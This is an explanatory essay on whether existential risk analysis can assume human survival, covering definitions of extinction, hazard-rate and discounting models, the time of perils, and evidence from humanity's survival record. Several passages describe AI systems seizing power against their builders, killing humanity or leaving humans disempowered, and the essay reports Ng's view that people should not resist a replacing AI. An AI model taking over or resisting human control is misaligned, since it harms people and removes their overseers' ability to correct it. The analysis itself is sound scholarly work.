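# Can human survival be assumed in existential risk analysis, and how would non-biological successors change the answer?

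## What does it mean for humanity to survive?

Existential risk analysis studies events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers estimate how likely such events are, compare causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and ask how much effort prevention deserves. Their work often starts from a survival baseline, the assumption, stated or not, that humanity will continue to exist throughout the period under study. Most ordinary long-range planning makes the same assumption. Whether it is sound depends on the evidence about danger and on what counts as survival, and researchers have never agreed on what counts.

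In one possible future, no humans are alive, but AI systems that humans built run the planet, maintain their own factories and power stations, and are spreading beyond Earth. In the everyday sense, humanity would be extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and in that sense humanity would still exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, holds that humanity has ended once machines have replaced people, even if the machines can do everything that people did. Other writers would first want to know whether the machines were conscious, or whether they could act for moral reasons.

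### Existential catastrophe

The standard definition of "existential risk" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity. Their bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes outcomes in which people are still alive, such as civilisation collapsing and never recovering, or a narrow and stunted form of advanced society taking hold for good.

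One item in the 2002 paper fits the definition badly. Under "bangs", the heading for sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out, Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans. In his example, the AI is told to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. But the AI is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a strict reading the disaster belongs under the second half of the definition, as a loss of potential. Listing it as an extinction makes sense only if "intelligent life" tacitly means humans, or at least beings whose existence has some value.

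Bostrom's 2013 revision adds two qualifiers. Extinction counts only if it is *premature*, and the potential at stake is for *desirable* development. The first qualifier is there because every species ends eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, and that isn't a failure of risk management. The second means that a machine civilisation can be a catastrophe if the kind of civilisation it develops into is not desirable. Bostrom also states that the end of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species need not be a catastrophe. If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, the result might be very desirable.

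In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. His usage is narrower than Bostrom's in two ways. First, a successor (any later bearer of intelligence that takes humanity's place) has to be a moral agent, so an intelligent machine that cannot weigh right and wrong would not count as part of humanity. Second, it has to come from us. If humans died out and another primate evolved high intelligence millions of years later, Earth-originating intelligent life would have resumed, but humanity's potential in Ord's sense would still be gone.

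Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of our species. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, two things make humans special among the species now on Earth: a high capacity for well-being, and the intelligence that has allowed large populations, rising living standards and some prospect of settling other planets. If another kind of entity took over and had both, its takeover need not be a catastrophe. Location doesn't matter either, since people thriving elsewhere after Earth became uninhabitable would have lost nothing essential. These points lead to defining existential catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". In the imagined future, then, whether the takeover is a catastrophe seems to depend entirely on whether the machines are sentient. But Greaves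 adds that machines without sentience might create large numbers of other beings who live well, in which case the takeover need not have been a catastrophe either.

Even the improved version leaves out disasters that people survive, so Greaves turns to definitions that measure lost value. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. On one version, C is an existential catastrophe if

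E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where E is expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90 per cent a reasonable choice and 50 per cent reasonable too. Suppose the future is worth 100 units in expectation and immediate extinction would reduce it to zero. With α at 50 per cent, an AI takeover that left an expected value of 40 would be an existential catastrophe, and one that left 60 would not, whether or not a single human lived through it.

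The vertical bar in the formula stands for conditioning, which means revising one's probabilities as if one had learned that C happened. This is a problem when an event reveals bad news without causing it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow because of the AI technology behind it, though most of its subjects do not know this and still have hope. If they find out, their expectations for the future collapse, so the formula classes the discovery as a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe had already happened. Greaves therefore leans towards counterfactual imaging, in which one considers what would follow if the event occurred, without counting facts that it merely reveals as its effects.

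Value-based definitions are suited to deciding what to prevent, but they are awkward for predicting whether humans will still exist, because applying them requires first judging how good the machines' future would be.

### Human extinction and total extinction

A second family of definitions is based on who remains, regardless of value. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes *terminal* extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from *final* extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. For example, a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might kill everyone to turn the planet into paperclips. This would be terminal extinction because our species would be gone, but not final extinction because the AI would remain. Torres adds *normative* extinction, in which the successors lack something they ought to have, such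 as consciousness. The paperclip scenario is also an example of this.

Torres drew these distinctions to criticize people in technology circles who warn about extinction, arguing that many of them care only about the final and normative kinds and would accept or even welcome the end of *Homo sapiens* if the right posthumans followed. A handful of quotations is too little evidence for a claim about what a whole set of movements believes. Effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most useful ways of doing good, is one of Torres's targets, yet the entry *Human extinction* on its own online forum defines the term narrowly, as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. The term is still ambiguous, however. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites a definition by Greaves and William MacAskill on which "human" includes any descendants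 of at least comparable moral status, biological or not. Someone working to replace our species could therefore agree with someone trying to preserve it that we must avoid human extinction.

MacAskill, another of Torres's targets, drew a similar distinction in 2025 for clarity. *Human extinction* happens when no members of the human lineage are left. MacAskill counts descendant species, posthumans and uploads (minds that run on computers as copies of particular human brains) as part of that lineage. *Total extinction* happens when no Earth-originating intelligent life is left. The machine civilisation in the opening example therefore involves human extinction but not total extinction. MacAskill concluded that most work on AI safety does little to prevent total extinction, because a hostile AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards. Such work makes the future better or keeps it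 under human control, which may matter just as much but needs a different argument.

Finneron-Burns describes three cases in which people live on but humanity seems to be over. In the first, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus robs everyone of the ability to reason. In the third, every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship. Someone who hopes that humanity has a future would take little comfort from any of these cases. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it can end through the loss of either the bodies or the rest.

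This proposal's requirement of a human body is hard to justify if uploads or AI systems could also reason, make art and enjoy their lives. Finneron-Burns borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction that it may make no difference to the universe which kind of being does these things, but it can make a difference to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. That kinship is a respectable reason for wanting humans to continue, but a less convincing reason for building the preference into a definition. The definition would also make estimates of the probability of extinction nearly impossible to interpret, because humanity could count as extinct while eight billion miserable people were alive. It seems better to keep "human extinction" for the end of the human lineage and to argue separately about what makes the lineage worth keeping.

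### Five outcomes

The table applies four of these concepts to five possible outcomes. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their builders' intentions. In the uploading case, everyone chooses to upload and no biological humans remain.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction | Human extinction | Total or final extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
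| AI takeover, no humans left | Yes | Yes | No | If most of the future's value is lost |
| AI takeover, humans kept alive | No | No | No | If most of the future's value is lost |
| Voluntary uploading | Yes | No | No | Not if the uploads are conscious and live well |
| Gradual change into another species | Yes | No | No | Not in itself |

The definitions agree only about the pandemic, and even then a later species might evolve intelligence, which would make the total extinction temporary. People disagree most about uploading, which MacAskill counts as continuing the human lineage and Finneron-Burns counts as humanity ending by consent.

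The third row is disempowerment, in which humans continue to exist but permanently lose control over their collective future. Many researchers would rank this among the worst outcomes, even though nobody need die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a separate existential endpoint from human extinction and irreversible civilisational collapse, and holds that it could happen even if people stayed alive and materially prosperous. It could also happen without a takeover, if institutions gradually handed decisions to AI systems until there was no realistic way of taking them back. Whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is less certain on Bostrom's definition, which concerns the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life, because machines in control might fulfil much of that potential.

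A probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" cannot be used as a probability of human extinction, because it includes futures in which humans survive and may leave out some in which they die out.

### Hazard rates

Analysts usually express the danger of extinction as a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given period provided that it has not happened before. If the rate stays at 1 per cent a century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is

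(1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 0.37.

If the risk of extinction is a constant 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. Any constant risk, however small, makes eventual extinction nearly certain, so anyone who expects humanity to last for millions of years must assume that the risk is extremely low or that it will fall.

A hazard rate is the rate of a particular event, so the result depends on which of the definitions above is used. Suppose, for illustration, that half of that 1 per cent comes from disasters that leave nothing behind and the other half from AI takeovers that kill everyone and leave a machine civilisation that never fails. After 100 centuries there is a 36.6 per cent chance that humans are still here, a 31.7 per cent chance that only machines are, and a 31.7 per cent chance that there is no one. People who agree on all these facts could still put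 the chance of survival at either 37 or 68 per cent, depending on whether they count the machine civilisation as humanity's survival.

### Three ways of assuming survival

People who take survival for granted may be doing any of three quite different things, and they rarely say which.

Some who assume survival are forecasting that extinction within their period is so unlikely that they can ignore it. This forecast needs evidence about the hazard rate of the event they have in mind, and it depends heavily on the length of the period. At 1 per cent a century, the risk is about 0.2 per cent over a twenty-year plan, which is small enough to ignore, but 63 per cent over a ten-thousand-year plan for nuclear waste. The forecast also depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom recalls that before the first atomic explosion there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know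 that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because people had to decide on what they knew then. Pessimists need evidence too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented global disaster does not imply that everyone dies, since populations are scattered and some would adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why dispersal and adaptation would fail to protect them.

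Other analysts use survival as a modelling device. They may think extinction quite likely, but they calculate only for the cases in which humanity survives, often because there seems to be nothing to calculate in the others. What they have to defend is the claim that the missing cases would not change the answer. Let p be the probability of survival. The full expected value of a policy is then

p × (value if humans survive) + (1 − p) × (value if they do not).

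Dropping the second term, which covers extinction, is harmless when the policies being compared don't change p, the probability of survival, or what happens after extinction. Otherwise it can mislead. Suppose p is 0.8, a future with humans is worth 100, and extinction leaves nothing of value. Policy A raises the worth of a future with humans to 110, and policy B raises p to 0.9. If we count only the cases where humanity survives, A is better, by 110 to 100. If we include the risk of extinction, B is better, by 90 to 88.

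Machine successors matter to that proviso. If a future without humans contained a civilisation worth 50 on the same scale, the totals would be 98 for A and 95 for B, and A would be ahead again. The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and whether a machine civilisation would be worth anything is a separate dispute. But an analyst who sets the second term to zero assumes that it would be worth nothing, usually without noticing.

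A study may also assume survival to limit its scope. A demographer who projects the population of Europe to 2100 leaves extinction out because the study is about births, deaths and migration. The demographer does not have to believe that extinction is unlikely, or show that including it would leave the numbers unchanged. However, anyone who uses the projection needs to justify assuming survival for their purpose. A pension fund can reasonably rely on it, since the fund would have no pensions to pay if humanity went extinct. A finance ministry that used the same projection to decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics would be relying on an assumption that nobody had examined for that purpose.

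## What do long-run models assume about survival?

### Discounting for extinction

Governments sometimes assign a probability to extinction when they value the distant future. The *Stern Review* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, estimated the costs of climate change and discounted the welfare of future people by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct. That rate implies about a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving a century. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, the same rate implies a 99.3 per cent chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which is about how long agriculture has existed.

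One reason economists discount future benefits is pure time preference, which treats a benefit as less important simply because it comes later. Many philosophers find this hard to justify, since a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, and Stern rejected it on ethical grounds. Another reason is the risk of extinction, because there may be no people in 2126 to benefit. In *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017) values the welfare of every generation equally, then weights it by the probability that it will come about. These weights shrink over time, as discount factors do, because the chance that humanity has died out grows.

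The right rate is also far lower than the ones economists apply to money. Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, uses a standard equation for the discount rate on consumption,

ρ = δ + ηg,

where δ allows for the uncertainty of there being a future, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Ng puts ρ at 3 to 5 per cent, mostly because of growth, and δ below 0.01 per cent, a tenth of Stern's figure. At 5 per cent, an income of $10,000 a year that starts in 201 years and never stops is worth $11.56 today. At 0.01 per cent, a stream of 10,000 units of welfare a year on the same schedule is worth about 98 million units.

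Ng values welfare regardless of who has it, and suggests that people should not try to stop an AI that would replace them and create more welfare. On that view, δ should allow for the risk that all welfare ends, not the risk of human extinction.

A fixed discount rate also treats the danger as something that nobody can change. Ng compares humanity to the owner of a house threatened by a bushfire. The likelier the house is to burn, the less sense it makes to redecorate. Clearing the brush around it may make more sense, but a house in constant danger is also worth less to save. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng shows that a higher risk can either raise or lower the willingness to spend on reducing it. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, by Méjean et al., uses a climate model in which policy changes the extinction risk, and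 finds that this risk affects the choice of policy more than climate damage does.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, conclude more pessimistically that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it. In their model, each person dies with probability m in each period, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. Selfish people discount the future at roughly m + M, since either event ends their consumption. People who value their descendants' consumption as their own can offset m by having children, but nobody can offset M. If births exactly replace deaths, these people's discount rate is M alone. However, the derivation holds M constant, while prevention is meant to lower it. Testing the conclusion therefore requires a model in which people can reduce the risk of extinction.

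### A constant risk in every century

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, analyses such a model in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He takes it from Toby Ord and makes three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v. The risk of catastrophe, r, is the same in every century. And every catastrophe is an extinction that leaves nothing of value behind. (Efforts to raise v itself, which MacAskill weighs against survival in a model called Surviving and Flourishing, are a separate matter.)

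Weighting each century by the chance of surviving it gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk and changes nothing afterwards. Every term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − r), and the total rises to v/r. The gain is

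v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v.

The action is worth one century of value (v) at either level of risk, because a lower risk makes the expected future proportionally longer. If the risk is 20 per cent, the action prevents a 20 per cent chance of losing a future worth 5v, which equals v. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 1,000v, and preventing a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it is also worth v.

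If v is the value of one century, cutting the risk by a fraction f gains fv. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk, and cutting the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of the value of a century. Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

Reductions of a fixed size look even less valuable to people who think the risk is high. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if it starts at 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20 per cent. Growiec and Prettner are right by this measure, although a cut of that size may be much easier to make when the risk is large.

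Thorstad also considers more generous assumptions. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people live in them or live better. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20 per cent and 50v at 0.2 per cent. If it is worth n² times as much, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Even n³, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, gives only 60.5v at 20 per cent. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk mainly for those who already think the risk is low. Assuming that people today can reduce the risk permanently also adds little. Cutting it by a tenth in every century to come, from 20 per cent to 18, gains five-ninths of v.

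Many arguments for preventing extinction leave out this later risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, sets out a typical one before disputing it on other grounds. Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. If 10 billion people live on it throughout, there will be 10 billion billion years of human life, and a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion adds about 9,000 of those years in expectation, while the same money spent on malaria nets adds 630.

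The calculation assumes that if humanity avoids the catastrophe in question, it will survive for a billion years with no other risk of extinction. Adding a background risk of 0.1 per cent a century shrinks the expected future from ten million centuries to about a thousand, and the donation then adds about one year of life. At 20 per cent a century, it adds less than two days. In this example, including background risk changes which charity ranks higher. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists neglecting this risk among the common errors in such calculations.

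### The time of perils

People who think that the risk is high and that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important usually believe that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, and that the risk will stay high until people learn to manage those means. If they survive that long, the risk will fall and stay low.

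Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the rest of the future is worth 999v, so the whole future is worth 0.8 × (v + 999v) = 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v. The gain would be only v if the risk stayed at 20 per cent for ever. This century's risk is the same in both cases, so the extra 199v comes entirely from the lower risk in later centuries.

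If the lower risk, s, begins next century, the gain from removing this century's risk is

v × r/s,

or v times the ratio of the present risk to the later one. With a later risk of 1 per cent, the gain is 20v, which is worth having but hardly astronomical. To gain a million centuries' worth, s would have to be one in five million per century. Unless later centuries are worth vastly more than this one, the astronomical stakes depend on survival being nearly secure once the danger has passed.

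The dangerous period also has to be short. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk stays at 20 per cent for some number of centuries before it falls.

| Later risk per century | 2 centuries of peril | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

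Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance each day of dying. One faces it only for a weekend and can expect a long and happy life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

Machine successors would change this calculation, because Thorstad assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. In the earlier example, the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later century. If half of this century's risk came from AI takeovers, each leaving a machine civilisation as valuable and as lasting as a human one, removing the whole risk would gain 100v instead of 200v. If the machines' later risk were only 0.01 per cent a century, removing this century's risk would count as a loss, because the machine civilisation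 would be expected to last longer. Anyone who finds that absurd has to value a century of machine civilisation less than a century of ours.

### Why the risk might fall

Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils followed by very low risk could make the stakes astronomical. But he doubts that anyone has shown that the risk will fall so far, since if powerful technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse.

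Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord expects something similar, and suggests that humanity as a whole might acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that the suggestion lacks detail. He argues that a country with 5 per cent of the world's population already has reason to protect those people, so uniting the world could make extinction at most twenty times as important to its government. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have made politics a little more patient, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. But the factor of twenty measures how much more a united world would care about the risk, and the risk itself could fall by more than that. For example, states that stopped competing might remove most of the danger of nuclear war without caring about the distant future.

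Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) tries to derive the fall in risk from economic growth. In his model, consumption raises risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a society that allocated its resources optimally would move workers and research into safety until the risk headed towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has several objections. The dangers that worry pessimists most, such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI, come more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Real governments don't allocate resources optimally, least of all to a public good whose benefits go mostly to foreigners and people not yet born. One reader,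 in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, suggested that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast, but had not checked this.

Other assumptions about growth lead to the opposite result. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI systems run the economy without limiting existential risk, and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises linearly over time and eventual extinction is certain. Faster growth shortens humanity's expected lifespan. These models show what would have to be true for growth to save or destroy humanity, but they are not evidence about which will happen.

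Settling other planets would protect humanity against disasters that strike only one planet. It would help most with asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, but Ord puts the total natural existential risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A pathogen or hostile AI that had overrun Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, since nothing could reach them faster than light and they might have years of warning. But Thorstad expects those settlements to take many millennia, and the argument needs a much shorter time of perils. Ng is more hopeful and thinks δ can stay small if people act responsibly over the next century or two, especially once they have begun to settle space.

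Advanced AI might also end the danger. If one well-disposed superintelligent system, or a single government that controlled such a system, gained a permanent lead over all rivals, it could suppress every other risk. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated for one paper. That is a large gap, because AI is among the main reasons for thinking the risk is high. In *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that the time of perils hypothesis lacks a proper basis in evidence and that he does not think existential risk is very high. In his paper, he is therefore using other people's 20 per cent figure to argue against them.

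### Uncertainty about the rate

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies to Thorstad and mainly objects that nobody knows that the risk is constant. Some dangers recur, such as asteroids, which might strike in any century, so the cumulative chance of a strike keeps growing. But developing superintelligent AI might endanger humanity only once, during the transition. It is also possible that superintelligence cannot be built, in which case the danger never existed and counting it as a new risk every century exaggerates it.

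The essay also gives a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something, perhaps a well-disposed AI, will make humanity's survival secure in the long run. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, and a 95 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. Removing this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 2,000v + 0.95 × v, or about 101v, roughly a hundred times the figure for constant risk. When a reader asked why the probability should be 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the reply was that it was a subjective judgement. At 0.5 per cent the gain is about 11v, and at 50 per cent about 1,000v. Uncertainty does defeat the claim that the stakes *must* be small, but their size depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can support well.

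The same reasoning applies to the choice between Stern's rate and Ng's. If they are equally likely to be right, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is the average of the chances the two rates imply. Survival is almost impossible at Stern's rate and has a probability of about 37 per cent at Ng's, so the average is about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates themselves would give 0.055 per cent a year and a mistaken survival chance of 0.4 per cent. If humanity is still here in 10,000 years, Ng's rate was almost certainly the better estimate. The average depends more on the lower rate the further ahead one looks, so treating a single figure such as 0.1 per cent as certain is harmless over a century but badly misleading over 10,000 years.

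### Events that cancel our influence

An intervention's long-run value depends on its effects lasting, as well as on survival. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether anyone can predictably affect the far future, and compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, while spending it on preventing an existential catastrophe slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation will exist a thousand years from now.

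That difference persists only until something cancels it. Tarsney calls the things that could do so exogenous nullifying events. A negative one is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway. A positive one creates a civilisation where there was none, for example if another intelligent species evolves on Earth or aliens arrive. In either case, it no longer matters whether the donation worked. If r is now the expected number of such events per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the donation is

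p × ∫ (value of civilisation at time t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the probability of survival. The exponential term works like Stern's discount rate, but it also covers recoveries, which Stern had no reason to include.

For p, Tarsney starts from a deliberately pessimistic guess that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Scaled to the share of that labour that $1 million can buy, this gives a p of 2 × 10^−14. If Earth's population stays at 10 billion indefinitely and each person adds one healthy year every year, the donation gains 0.0002 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts. To match the public health programme, the effect would have to last 50 million years on average, which means a rate of nullifying events of one in 500,000 per century. But Tarsney also mentions published estimates of the risk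 from biotechnology that would put p as high as 8 × 10^−10. The effect would then have to last only 1,250 years, not far beyond the thousand years that Stern's rate allows.

Expansion into space changes the result again. In one model, Tarsney assumes that civilisation eventually spreads in all directions at a constant speed, so its value grows roughly with the cube of time. In one scenario, 300 million people live around the average star. In another, computers capture most of a star's energy and run the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives. Any constant r, however small, eventually overtakes this growth, but an enormous amount of value may accumulate first.

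Tarsney finds a time of perils plausible but keeps r constant because he wants his assumptions to be unfavorable to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what people ought to do. His model also begins a thousand years from now, when a perilous period would probably be over. And he points out that the dangers people fear most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so others may replace them if they fade. When he allows for uncertainty about r and the other quantities, the case for the long-term donation gets stronger, but on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Better estimates of extinction risk will not settle whether people should act on such probabilities, because that is a question about rational choice.

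Tarsney's target outcome is the existence of an intelligent civilisation, which he treats as roughly equivalent to humanity surviving the next thousand years. The equivalence fails if AI systems could replace humans in that time and keep a civilisation going, because preventing such a takeover would not make the target outcome more likely.

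## Does humanity's long past show that it is safe?

All of these models need a figure for the hazard rate, and humanity's survival so far is one piece of evidence about it. *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 to 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it faced ice ages, epidemics and huge volcanic eruptions with only simple technology. How strongly this record suggests that humanity will survive another century depends on which dangers were present throughout that period.

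### What survival rules out

*Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct, so there are no past extinctions from which to measure a rate. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and eruptions, would miss unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by asking which natural extinction rates are compatible with humanity having survived this long.

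If the risk of extinction is constant at a rate of μ per year, as in Tarsney's model, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it is about 10 per cent, and at the comparison baseline of 1 in 100 million it is 99.8 per cent. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. These limits are lower if the human record is taken to start earlier.

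| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk at which survival had a 10% chance | Annual risk at which it had a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

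These figures measure how well each rate fits the record, but how probable a rate is also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Someone who initially found 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 100 million equally plausible should now favour the lower rate by a million to one. The higher rate would still be favoured by anyone who started out a billion to one in its favour, though it is hard to see what could justify that starting point.

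The rate doesn't have to be constant, because the calculation also limits the average rate over the whole period. The limit still applies today as long as natural risk has not risen. Humans are now more numerous and widespread, so the risk has probably fallen, but the calculation leaves this out because its purpose is to set an upper limit.

The weakest limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, is about 0.7 per cent a century. Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year is fourteen times higher, and a species that faced it every year would have less than one chance in 10^86 of lasting 200,000 years. If Stern's rate is right today, human-made dangers must account for more than nine-tenths of it.

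The two-million-year record is harder to interpret because *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during that time. The survival of the genus shows that the human lineage continued in some form, but not that any one species was safe. This record is the right one for someone who wants the lineage to continue, but the shorter records are more relevant for someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* in particular.

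### Other species and natural disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their limits with the extinction rates of other species. Biologists express these rates per million species-years, so a rate of 1 means that one species in a million dies out each year. In these units, the limit of 1 in 87,000 is about 11. The highest mammal estimate they collect is 1.8, and others based on fossils or on family trees reconstructed from DNA are well below 1. Researchers often use 1 as a benchmark for species in general, but *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) presents evidence that the true rate is substantially lower.

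Humanity's closest relatives survived for somewhat less time than typical mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median species lifespan for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These lifespans are still consistent with the limits.

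Most large natural disasters are also too rare to exceed these limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit Earth about once in 6 million years, and the lava floods that geologists link to mass extinctions happen about once in 32 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. But by one estimate, supervolcanoes erupt more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year if each eruption killed everybody.

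Humanity can evidently survive very large volcanic eruptions. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population collapse at the time. This evidence counts against the view, held by some researchers, that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity.

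### The anthropic shadow

However dangerous the world is, anyone who examines the past will find that their own species has survived, so its survival may not be evidence of safety. For example, suppose a researcher studies ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because nobody who had died of a heart attack could have been in the group.

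Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this reasoning to natural disasters. The shadow of the title is the set of past events that nobody could observe, because they would have prevented observers from existing. In the authors' simplest model, a supervolcano has a probability P of erupting in a million years, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving an eruption. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, half of all possible histories contain an eruption, but only a tenth of those leave survivors. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain an eruption is

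PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

"Anthropic Shadow" concludes that survivors who judge by their own past will underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q, the chance that humanity survives the event, approaches zero, so the paper argues that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They see a possible example in the record of impact craters, which lacks large recent ones. The one clear exception is Chicxulub, the 65-million-year-old crater that many scientists connect with the end of the dinosaurs. A much larger or more recent impact might have prevented humans from evolving. They expect the same bias in other estimates that rely on Earth's own history, which is the main source of estimates for supervolcanoes. Astronomers can reduce the bias by using telescopes to count dangerous asteroids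 or watch stars explode in other galaxies.

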